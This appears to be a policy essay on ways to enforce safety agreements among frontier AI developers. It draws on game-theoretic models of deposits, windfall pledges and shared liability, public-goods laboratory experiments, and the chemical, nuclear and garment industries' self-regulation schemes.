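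The case against over-regulation is weaker than the case for sanctions, because the model leaves out harm to the public. At a 10% risk, two unsafe developers earn 69 each and two safe ones earn 51, but a disaster that injured bystanders could easily outweigh the difference. The model also assumes that an enforcer can recognize a breach and slow down the developer responsible. A real developer would need access to its rival's records to recognize a breach, and a contract or a regulator to slow the rival down.

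### Giving away the winnings

Another approach is to make winning less valuable. If the loser in the example based on Tan's model received 45% of the value instead of 10%, deploying first would be worth −32.5 and waiting −27.5, so each developer would prefer to wait.

A Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise to donate a large part of any extreme profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines whether developers would sign one and how it would affect safety.

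In their model, each developer chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If no disaster follows, the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. A disaster leaves everyone with 0.

Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.2 above its rival's. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the rival could overtake it by choosing just under 0.4. The rival would do so because it would expect a payoff of almost 0.4 from winning and 0.3 from losing. The highest safety level at which the rival has no reason to overtake is the lead divided by e, which is 0.4 here. If the leader chooses that level, it wins with a 60% chance of disaster, and the expected payoffs are 0.4 for the leader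 and 0.2 for the rival.

Now suppose both developers have promised to donate 65% of the prize, and each values a donated dollar at 80 cents, whoever gives it. The rival minds losing less, because most of the prize will go to causes it likes. It has too little to gain from overtaking, so the leader can choose full safety without being overtaken. The leader's payoff rises to 0.87 and the rival's to 0.70.

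Bova and colleagues find that developers have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. In one example, two developers that do not yet know who will lead would each pledge the entire prize if they valued a donated dollar at about 58 cents or more. With five developers, the same formula gives a threshold of 33 cents.

Developers can have less reason to stay committed once they know who is ahead. Bova and colleagues conclude that developers would rarely want to withdraw, although the winner might want to renegotiate a smaller pledge. Their formulas seem to support a less optimistic view in the two-developer example. If both developers pledged everything and valued donations at 80 cents on the dollar, any leader more than 0.4 ahead would do better without the clause, which would happen 64% of the time. Such a leader would choose a safety level above 0.8 anyway, so its withdrawal would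 cost good causes a great deal of money but do less damage to safety.

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no developer can benefit from the others' pledges while keeping its own winnings. As with climate deposits, however, the others might go ahead without a developer that refused. The model also assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with windfall profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, but they argue that developers have so much to gain from the clause that they would look for ways to make it binding.

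Even a binding clause would not amount to oversight, because the winner would owe the same share whether it had been careful or reckless, and nobody would inspect its models.

### How large a deposit would have to be

Whether a developer keeps its deposit does depend on its conduct, but the value of AI leadership could make the required deposit enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that leadership is worth $500 billion and that cheating raises a developer's chance of winning it by 10 percentage points. Cheating is then worth $50 billion on average. Under the coalition model's deposit condition, the developer must put up at least $50 billion if detection is certain, and at least $100 billion if an evaluator catches half of all breaches.

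A small head start may be enough to raise a developer's chance of winning by ten percentage points. With the figures in Gan's main example, three evenly matched developers each have a one in three chance, and a lead of a little under six months raises one developer's chance to about 43%. A one-year lead raises it to 55%, which would raise the required deposit to roughly $110 billion even if detection were certain.

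Mistakes by the evaluator increase the deposit required. If it catches half of all breaches but also wrongly finds one honest developer in ten in breach, the deposit must be $125 billion, and an honest developer would lose $12.5 billion of it on average.

Developers could reduce these sums by changing what they promise. A pact that delayed each release by two weeks would give a developer that cheated a much smaller lead than a pact that delayed it by six months. Better detection would also reduce the required deposit, but not below the full gain from cheating.

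### Holding a developer's chips in escrow

Patell and Guest also suggest ways around the three problems they see with escrow: when to return the assets, how much to demand, and how to stop a much stronger depositor from taking the assets back.

To avoid a fixed return date, they suggest placing AI chips in a country over which the depositor has little control. The depositor could still use the chips remotely to train and run models, so the arrangement could last indefinitely. If the depositor broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Another option is to return the assets only after a long wait, starting when the depositor's AI reaches an agreed level. Rivals could use that time to catch up or negotiate.

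Powerful AI could make its owner so rich that losing a deposit of today's size would hardly matter. Patell and Guest therefore mention two alternatives: assets that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, and a deposit that grows with the economy. Chips may hold their deterrent value better than cash, since a developer in a close race needs them to keep up. Losing them would slow the developer down, much as punishment slows a cheat in Han and colleagues' model. But new chips make older ones less important, so the developer would have to keep adding to the deposit.

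To keep a powerful state from seizing the assets, the holder could destroy them as soon as it saw a violation. The state would then have to attack its rival and the holder at the same time. A company is more likely to go to court or ask its own government to pressure the host.

Patell and Guest regard all this as speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today. The host would also have the same trouble detecting a breach as a bank holding a cash deposit. Even with the chips in its territory, the host would not automatically know what the developer was doing with them, or with the chips it kept at home.

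### Making developers liable for one another

A large enough disaster could cost more than any single developer could pay. A developer has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond what it can pay for, because the victims would bear it. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes requiring the other frontier developers to cover the rest. The idea comes from the state funds that make American insurers pay the claims of an insurer that fails.

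For example, if a developer caused $300 billion of damage and could pay only $100 billion, the other developers would owe the remaining $200 billion, divided according to how risky each of them is. A formula could estimate riskiness from a company's computing power, model size and AI revenue. A rival assigned a quarter of the remainder would owe $50 billion. If an audit of the first developer cut the chance of such a disaster by one percentage point, it would save that rival $500 million on average.

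This is why Friedman expects developers to watch each other. They could agree on safety practices, outside audits and sharing safety tools, or set up a joint insurance fund that charged careless members more. Developers usually know more about the technology than regulators do and can react faster. They might need an antitrust exemption to cooperate in this way.

One objection is that a developer might take more risks if others will help pay for the damage. In response, Friedman mainly proposes that the others pay only after the responsible developer has used up its own funds. This could bankrupt a company whose staff are needed to contain the damage, so Friedman also considers starting the shared payments earlier and treating them as loans that the company must repay.

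Another difficulty, judging from Tan's model, is that shared liability could weaken the deterrent unless developers used it to restrain one another. In the earlier example, deploying first was worth −15 and waiting −45. A penalty of 70 for causing a catastrophe would reduce the value of deploying first by 35 on average, to −50, so each developer would prefer to wait. But if a developer also had to pay 20 towards its rival's catastrophe, waiting would be worth −55, and it would again prefer to deploy.

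Developers might also respond by helping each other avoid blame, since a finding against one would cost them all. The scheme depends on courts that regularly hold developers responsible, as Friedman recognizes. It would also require legislation, so it could not begin as a voluntary commitment.

### Paying for verification and rewarding members

Whether an agreement is possible can depend on the cost of monitoring. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models mutual restraint between two countries, each of which must be able to detect a secret advance in time to respond. The time available shrinks as computing power grows, so the countries need increasing amounts of monitoring. In one comparison, halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible until almost the end of the 32nd month, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

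The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban the largest training runs, track AI chips and put large clusters of them under inspection. Members of the treaty's executive council, at first only the United States and China, would fund the regular budget, and the council would decide how much each member owed.

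This obliges members to pay, which is a firmer commitment than a yearly donation. But the council adopts the budget by consensus, so either founding member could block funding for the body that monitors it.

The draft encourages other countries to join by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and it allows economic sanctions where these are not enough. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. In the coalition model, outsiders gained the most because they benefited without contributing. Under this draft, they would lose access to a valuable technology, provided members could keep the chips from them.

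Kapelko proposes a voluntary scheme for companies that would pay for itself. A broker would arrange deals in which developers shared data or computing power, charge a fee on each deal and spend the money on safety research. Developers would join because the broker saved them more in negotiating costs than it charged. Because cooperation also speeds up AI development, the fee would have to reflect the extra danger. Kapelko shows that the scheme fails if too much of the research it funds makes models more capable, because each new deal would then speed up the race more than it improved safety.

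## Laboratory experiments on deposits, pledges and penalties

In the models of deposits and penalties, players work out which choice pays best and then make it. Economists test whether people do this by having volunteers play similar games for small sums of real money. Most of these games have the same structure as the coalition model, in which players contribute to a public good, something that benefits everyone in the group whether or not they helped pay for it.

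### Deposits with and without full membership

In the deposit game that Cherry and McEvoy tested in 2013, players first decided whether to join an agreement and hand over a deposit. If enough joined, the members chose their contributions, and those who kept the agreement got their deposits back. If too few joined, the experimenters returned all the deposits immediately and the group played an ordinary contribution game.

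With deposits, groups earned almost as much as possible when the agreement needed every player. When a majority was enough, deposits were far less effective and sometimes disrupted cooperation.

The joining rule probably matters so much because a majority rule lets a player stay out, risk no deposit, and hope that the others contribute.

The experiment can't show how a real group would adopt a rule of full membership, because the experimenters imposed the rule. Players therefore had no reason to think the others might go ahead without them.

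### Deterrence or coordination

A deposit might work through deterrence, because cheating would cost a player more than it gained. It might also work through coordination, because players who see others pay the deposit become more confident that those others will contribute, and so contribute themselves. *Climate clubs in the laboratory* (Casari and Tavoni, 2024) cites a well-known estimate that about half of people are to some degree conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do.

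An experimenter can separate the two explanations by making the deposit too small to deter cheating. Suppose a player who cheats gains 6 and forfeits a deposit of 3. The player still gains 3 overall, so if deposits worked only by deterrence, this one should make no difference.

Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, tested such deposits and found that agreements could still raise contributions. The agreements remained highly effective when players were unsure how much the public good would benefit them. Cherry and McEvoy concluded that even small deposits help people coordinate.

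I would not rule out deterrence entirely.

Even a deposit of 3 cuts the profit from cheating in half, which may be enough to deter a player who already feels uneasy about it. An experimenter would also have to return the deposit to players who cheat to isolate the effect of coordination.

Evidence on small fines is also mixed. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, review three experiments in which groups voted on whether to fine members automatically. Fines too low to deter had no significant effect in two and raised contributions in the third. Paying in advance may reassure people in a way that the threat of a small fine does not, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

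For AI developers, the two explanations could imply deposits that differ by tens of billions of dollars. If a developer might gain $50 billion by cheating, a $500 million deposit would barely deter it. The deposit could still help developers that are willing to test their models if they trust their rivals to do the same. But a developer that planned to cheat could also pay it to look trustworthy cheaply.

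Much of the laboratory evidence on deposits comes from the same few researchers. Cherry and McEvoy also co-wrote *Providing global public goods using monetary deposits*, a 2025 study that combines theory and experiments and is listed in CitEc's citation profile of David M. McEvoy.

### Members who pay for their own enforcer

In the coalition model, members who must pay for an enforcer provide more of the public good, because the agreement needs more members to be worthwhile. McEvoy and colleagues tested this prediction in 2008 with 160 students, who played in groups of ten for 13 rounds and earned $23 on average. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round to limit the effect of reputation. Players could see how many others had joined or refused, but they could not talk.

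Each contribution gave everyone in the group 3 experimental dollars, worth 30 US cents. The students played one of four versions of the game:

- *Low cost:* a contribution cost 7, and members kept their word automatically.
- *High cost:* a contribution cost 15.08, and members again kept their word automatically.
- *Paid enforcer:* a contribution cost 7 and the enforcer cost each member another 8.08. Members could cheat, but they had an 80% chance of an audit and a fine of 6 if it caught them.
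- *Paid enforcer, full membership:* the rules were the same, but all ten players had to join.

| Version | Members needed | Agreements formed | Members who kept their word | Average contributions per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 3 | 96.2% | Automatic | 4.10 |
| High cost | 6 | 61.5% | Automatic | 3.81 |
| Paid enforcer | 6 | 53.8% | 68.4% | 2.46 |
| Paid enforcer, full membership | 10 | 88.5% | 71.3% | 6.31 |

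According to the model, every group should have formed an agreement with exactly the number of members it needed, and every member should have contributed. Groups with a paid enforcer should therefore have made six contributions, twice as many as the low-cost groups, but they made 2.46, compared with 4.10 in the low-cost groups.

The high-cost version helps explain the shortfall of 3.54 contributions. Its members faced the same total cost as those with a paid enforcer but could not cheat, and their groups still fell 2.19 contributions short of six. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this 2.19 to the higher cost and membership requirement, and the remaining 1.35 to members being able to cheat.

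The students' earnings may explain why agreements that needed six members often failed. In the high-cost version, each member of a six-member agreement earned 11 and each outsider earned 26, while everyone earned 8 if no agreement formed. A player who became the sixth member gained 3 and raised each outsider's earnings by 18. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that some players held out for the outsider's payoff and others may have refused to let anyone have it. Requiring full membership removes both motives because it leaves no outsiders.

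However, it did not reduce cheating much. The difference between 68.4% and 71.3% compliance was not statistically significant, even though the average penalty of 4.8 experimental dollars exceeded the gain of 4 from cheating. That margin of 0.8 experimental dollars was worth only 8 US cents, and the experimenters did not tell the students what the average penalty was. A student who misjudged the odds or enjoyed a gamble would lose little on average by cheating. McEvoy and colleagues conclude that agreements may need stricter enforcement than theory suggests.

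The experimenters fixed the audit rate and subtracted the fee from members' earnings, so the students did not decide how much to spend on enforcement. The results therefore do not show whether members would fund an enforcer properly. A group of AI companies might prefer a cheap inspector that rarely found anything.

### Punishing cheats while outsiders go free

In *When does informal enforcement work?*, Aakre, Helland and Hovi (2016) let players free ride either by staying out of an agreement or by joining it and breaking their promise. Players could also spend their own money to punish one another.

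Punishing members who broke their promises did not improve compliance when players could stay out without being punished. When players could punish outsiders as well, enforcement raised compliance significantly, and players were more willing to pay for it. Aakre and colleagues conclude that earlier findings that punishment increases cooperation apply only where people have to take part.

These results apply most directly to schemes in which AI companies police one another. They apply less directly to a court or a bank holding deposits, which does not have to decide each time whether punishing a cheat is worth the expense. But a company could still avoid a court-enforced agreement by not signing it.

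Requiring everyone to join is one solution, but getting everyone to join may be difficult in larger groups. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, compared groups of four, eight and twelve. Players said whether they were willing to bind themselves to contribute. The willing players then voted on whether to go ahead, and a single "no" vote blocked the agreement. Binding agreements almost never formed in groups of eight or twelve.

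In the groups of eight, each player started with 10 points. If seven bound themselves to contribute and the eighth contributed nothing, the seven would each end with 20 points and the outsider with 31. With no agreement and no voluntary contributions, everyone would keep 10. Most players were willing to accept an agreement that left out only one or two people, but a small minority objected strongly. Larger groups were more likely to include somebody who would vote against it.

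This seems to conflict with the 88.5% success rate in McEvoy and colleagues' groups of ten. The results probably differ because McEvoy and colleagues' rules did not allow a smaller agreement, so a player who refused could not hope to benefit from one. In Detemple and Kosfeld's game, the others could still go ahead without that player. For AI companies, the number of signatories may matter less than whether a company that refuses expects the others to proceed. Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, and sixteen signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024. Both groups were larger than the groups of four in which binding agreements did form.

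Another solution is to penalize outsiders. Casari and Tavoni tested a "climate club", whose members cooperate with each other and punish those who do not. They recruited 315 students, put them in groups of three for 30 rounds and compared five versions of a public goods game. The players in each group differed in size, and those who faced punishment could retaliate.

The club increased cooperation compared with a game without clubs or punishment, but it did not increase the group's total surplus. Players paid a fee to punish others, their targets paid a fine, and retaliation added to the losses.

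Punishment also took fewer points from the largest player than from the smallest. The largest player gained 4 points by keeping its 12 instead of contributing them and lost only 2 for each player that punished it, so it broke even if both of the others did. The smallest player gained 8 by keeping its points and lost 8 for each player that punished it. If AI companies relied on one another for enforcement, the company they most needed to restrain might likewise be the hardest to punish.

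### Pledges that players set for themselves

Del Ponte and colleagues recruited 371 people through the National University of Singapore for an online game in groups of three. In each of 18 rounds, players chose how much to produce, up to 40 units. Each unit earned 12, but higher total production raised the chance of a disaster that wiped out a player's earnings for the round.

If everyone acted selfishly, each player would produce 25.8 units, the risk of disaster would be 60%, and average earnings would be about 124. If each produced 19.2 units, the risk would fall to 33% and average earnings would rise to about 154.

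After three ordinary rounds, some groups began making pledges. Players proposed their own limits, the group voted on them, and each player decided whether to join. In some groups, members paid 8 for each unit above their pledge, and the experimenters divided the money among the members. Some groups also had peer evaluation, in which players awarded each other reputation points. The player with the most points at the end had a tree planted in their name.

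| Version | Average production | Average pledge | Players who joined | Members' pledges below their earlier production | Production choices within the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added rules | 23.5 | None | None | None | None |
| Peer evaluation | 23.2 | None | None | None | None |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 25.4 | 85% | 33% | 91% |
| Pledges and peer evaluation | 23.5 | 25.7 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
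| Pledges and penalties | 24.0 | 26.3 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| All three | 23.6 | 26.0 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

None of the arrangements reduced production. Most players joined and kept their pledges, but the average pledge was higher than average production in every version. A player who pledged 20 units and produced 26 would owe a penalty of 48, but could have avoided it by pledging 26.

Penalties improved compliance, at least when there was no peer evaluation. With peer evaluation, adding penalties reduced the share of players who joined from 89% to 67%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

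Peer evaluation worked no better. Players gave fewer points to those who produced more, but receiving fewer points did not lead them to produce less afterwards. Ambitious pledges did not earn extra points, and in groups without penalties, players who made unambitious pledges received more.

Scoring AI companies by the share of promises they keep could likewise reward easy promises. The penalty in this game was large enough to bring production down to the best level for the group if everyone joined and made a sufficiently ambitious pledge. The experiment did not test limits that an outsider set and imposed on everyone.

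### From students to AI companies

*How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviewed 165 studies of such games. Students were the only participants in 92 of the studies, and about half of the games had fewer than 200 players. Two studies compared how people behaved in a game with how much they donated for carbon credits, and found that the game may predict donations poorly.

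Some of the differences that Martin and colleagues identify between games and climate policy also apply to AI. Players in most games start with no shared history and contribute money, whereas AI companies have a history of rivalry and may have to hold back something profitable to keep a safety promise. AI companies also answer to investors, unlike students who give up a few cents in an experiment.

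In *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, players with unequal amounts of money had to reach a joint target or face a 50% chance of losing everything they had left. Inequality made success less likely, but letting players communicate greatly improved their chances. In successful groups, the richer players tended to signal early that they would pay more. Experiments in which players cannot talk may therefore underestimate what a few chief executives could agree on, particularly if the richest company moved first.

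A more serious difference is that AI developers can hide their actions. In Del Ponte and colleagues' game, everyone could see what the others had produced after each round. McEvoy and colleagues' auditors never made mistakes, and the students knew their chance of facing an audit. The experimenters also ran the enforcement system, so no group had to find a trustworthy judge or give it access to private records. An AI agreement would need similarly reliable monitoring, and a trustworthy judge with access to developers' records, before its deposits or fines could work as they do in the laboratory.

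The games also leave out the decisive lead that a developer might gain by cheating. The success of small deposits is therefore the finding least likely to carry over to AI development, because it depends on players who want to cooperate once they trust each other. A developer intent on winning could exploit that trust.

The finding that players avoid penalties by making easy promises is much more likely to hold for companies. Del Ponte and colleagues' theoretical analysis predicts it even for players who care only about money, and companies have lawyers who can word commitments so that they require very little. The problem of outsiders probably applies to companies too, since it appeared in experiments with deposits, paid enforcers and peer punishment.

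## Studies of self-regulation in the chemical, nuclear and garment industries

Chemical makers, nuclear utilities and clothing brands each set up a joint safety scheme after a disaster damaged their whole industry's reputation. The schemes ran for years among firms with shareholders, lawyers and confidential information, so studies of them can cover some of what the laboratory games leave out.

| Scheme | Who inspected | Who paid | What happened to a firm that failed |
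|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | The companies themselves, then outside certifiers from 2005 | Member companies | Private pressure, with no expulsions in the first decade |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Its own staff and operators from other plants | Nuclear utilities | A bad grade that other chief executives saw, and sometimes a report to the regulator |
| Bangladesh Accord (garments) | Engineers working for the Accord | Brands, in proportion to their purchases | Factories lost orders, and brands faced arbitration |
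| The Alliance (garments) | Engineers working for the Alliance | Brands, according to the size of their purchases | Factories lost orders, but unions could not take brands to arbitration |

### Responsible Care

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls showing that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and that the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

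The codes let companies decide what results to aim for. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), only a consultant saw the individual results at first.

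The association could expel members but said it never had, although some firms reportedly resigned under pressure. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains this restraint, because it limits the penalties competitors can agree to impose on each other.

Outsiders struggled to get information from member plants. In 1992, the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, called 192 of them with nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

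King and Lenox could still check what members did, because American law requires plants that handle large amounts of listed chemicals to report their emissions every year. They used the records of 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they estimated what a plant of each size and industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

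Members improved their scores more slowly than similar non-members, by 0.045 points a year, which is small given the scores' standard deviation of 0.8. When King and Lenox looked at how firms changed after joining or leaving, the effect was no longer statistically significant, though few firms had joined or left. They were fairly confident that membership had not sped up improvement, but more cautious about concluding that membership had slowed it.

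After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members. A simple before-and-after comparison would still have made the programme look like a success, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade.

### Who joins a voluntary programme

Firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were large, had well-known names, or polluted more than others in the same line of business. A study can mistake such differences between firms that choose to join and firms that don't, known as a selection effect, for an effect of joining.

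Comparing firms that join a voluntary programme with firms that don't can understate or overstate the programme's effect. Heavy polluters may join because they have the most to fear from lawsuits, and then improve slowly because their plants are hard to clean up. Firms that have already ordered cleaner equipment may join because the promise requires nothing more of them, and the programme then gets credit for the equipment. Similarly, if the companies that signed the Seoul commitments publish more safety tests than other AI developers, that alone would not show that signing was the reason.

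Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons a company might join a self-regulation program that had no direct effect on the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the whole company more likely to join, but it would not directly make a Dow plant in Louisiana cleaner. Comparing the Louisiana plant with similar plants whose owners faced less pressure elsewhere therefore helps isolate the effect of membership. The method assumes that cleaner techniques developed at one of a company's plants do not spread to its other plants.

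A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase equals about four years of reductions. An earlier draft of the study, which covered fewer plants, put the effect on air pollution per employee between a 2% cut and a 12% rise. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that the program increased it.

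*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), however, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% of the same starting rate. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, but even the smaller reduction was worth $180 million a year.

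The difference may arise because an explosion damages a company's own equipment and injures its staff, while toxic emissions mostly harm other people. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that plants follow safety rules out of self-interest. They found no significant advantage for members between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up. By the same reasoning, an AI company's promise to protect its model weights from theft is easier to believe than a promise to delay a profitable release, because theft would also hurt the company.

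### What outside certification changed

In the mid-1990s, the association began offering its members reviews by teams of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. A team checked, for example, whether a company had a written plan for a transport accident, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. About half the members had had a review by July 2000.

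Responsible Care made certification by outside auditors compulsory in 2005, with renewal every three years. King and Lenox's research may have contributed to this change. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited their study with a direct role in improving the program.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Studies like these can miss a small benefit, but the lack of effect is plausible because the auditors were certifying management systems,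 and a company can have an orderly system without polluting any less. Similarly, an auditor who confirmed that an AI company had the controls and committees named in the White House accord might learn little about how dangerous its models were.

Membership may even have weakened government oversight. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members had fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace safety agency, and possibly more lenient ones. Their overall chance of an inspection did not fall, but planned inspections are the only kind not triggered by a problem or by something else that drew attention to the plant.

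The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still runs the programme. According to its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024), nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits. Members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%, with 14% more facilities reporting them. These figures, like the halving of emissions in the 1990s, lack a comparison group.

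Chemical distributors, the firms that store and deliver the products, ran a stricter programme. Their association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to have an outside firm check their environmental policies. It expelled nine more over compulsory on-site audits, which its members had voted for in 1998. Nash attributes this strictness to the manufacturers that supplied the distributors. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors' practices, and the distributors preferred one common audit to a separate one from every supplier. A distributor that did badly could lose its suppliers, a much more serious threat than a trade association's disapproval.

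### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year to inspect their plants. They fund it, and every company that operates a nuclear plant belongs to it. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this an unusual step because the industry gave INPO authority to press individual members to change.

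INPO's teams, which include experienced operators from other plants, visit each site about every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. The public does not see the grades, but the chief executives of all the utilities learn them at a yearly meeting. Claims Journal (2010) attributes INPO's success more to this harsh private criticism and the involvement of top executives than to fines or public embarrassment. An executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to face colleagues who know that an accident at one plant could close all of theirs. Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, is named for this shared danger.

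Peer pressure did not always work by itself. Rees describes how INPO privately criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote to the owner's board, blaming senior management, and the company's two top executives left soon after.

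INPO can also take its findings to the NRC. It had done so twice by the time King and Lenox wrote, and one of those cases led to a shutdown. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The NRC has kept its own inspectors. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found in 1991 that the NRC had access to INPO's reports, but saw no evidence that it used them as a substitute for inspections. The NRC had, however, sometimes decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry.

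Insurance gives utilities a financial reason to cooperate with INPO. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The utilities' own mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Devanney traces INPO's founding to the Price-Anderson Act, which makes reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any plant, much as Friedman proposes for AI developers. He probably gives the law too much credit, because in 1979 an owner's share was at most $5 million per reactor, far less than the owner would lose if the government closed the reactor.

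American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time in the three years before 2010. A plant that runs steadily probably has fewer breakdowns, but running time is not a direct measure of safety. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits improvements over the previous 20 years to, among other causes, a strong independent regulator, the utilities' own safety culture and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

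Researchers can't separate these causes as they tried to for chemicals, because all the utilities joined INPO and left no comparison group. The case for INPO therefore rests mainly on Rees's detailed history and the long-term trend. INPO's inspectors also missed at least one serious problem, as did the NRC. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

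### Could AI companies run an INPO?

There are about as few frontier developers as nuclear utilities, which should make it easier for their chief executives to put pressure on each other. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, could bring them together to do this.

AI developers are less exposed to each other's failures than nuclear utilities were. A disaster caused by one company's model might lead to strict rules for everyone, but a smaller failure could send its customers to a rival. A utility had nothing comparable to gain from a neighbour's accident. Shared liability of the kind Friedman proposes would put AI developers in a position closer to that of the utilities.

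Competition is a bigger obstacle. When INPO began, most utilities had a local monopoly and regulators set their prices, so a utility could lend an experienced operator to another plant without helping a competitor. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers inspect its unreleased models would show them its most valuable secrets. An AI version of INPO would probably need permanent inspectors who could not go back to work for a competitor.

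About half of American reactors later passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power in competitive markets. The economist Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not get worse after these sales and improved on some measures. But power companies all sell the same product, whereas AI developers compete to release a better one a few months before their rivals.

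Of these conditions, a regulator is the one AI companies are least able to supply themselves. American law requires a nuclear reactor to have an operating licence that inspectors can suspend, but it has no such requirement for AI developers. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, where, as in AI, companies compete and guard their technology. It recommended an industry safety institute as a supplement to stronger government regulation. Peach Bottom suggests that AI also needs government regulation alongside any industry body, since one shutdown order achieved more there than years of private criticism.

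### The Bangladesh Accord

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors working for Western brands had visited factories in the building, but their job was to check working conditions, not structural safety.

The following month, brands and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered around 1,600 factories. It was a five-year contract run by a committee with equal numbers of brand and union seats and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization.

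Each brand that signed the Accord paid a fee proportional to how much clothing it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year, which gave the inspectors dedicated revenue. The Accord had to publish each inspection report within six weeks. If a factory refused to make repairs, every signatory had to stop buying from it. The brands also had to agree to commercial terms under which their suppliers could afford the repairs.

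A union could bring a complaint against a brand to the committee and then to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award. The unions used this procedure against two brands in 2016, arguing that the brands had not made their suppliers repair factories on time or helped make the repairs affordable. The cases went to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, where a tribunal ruled in September 2017 that they could proceed.

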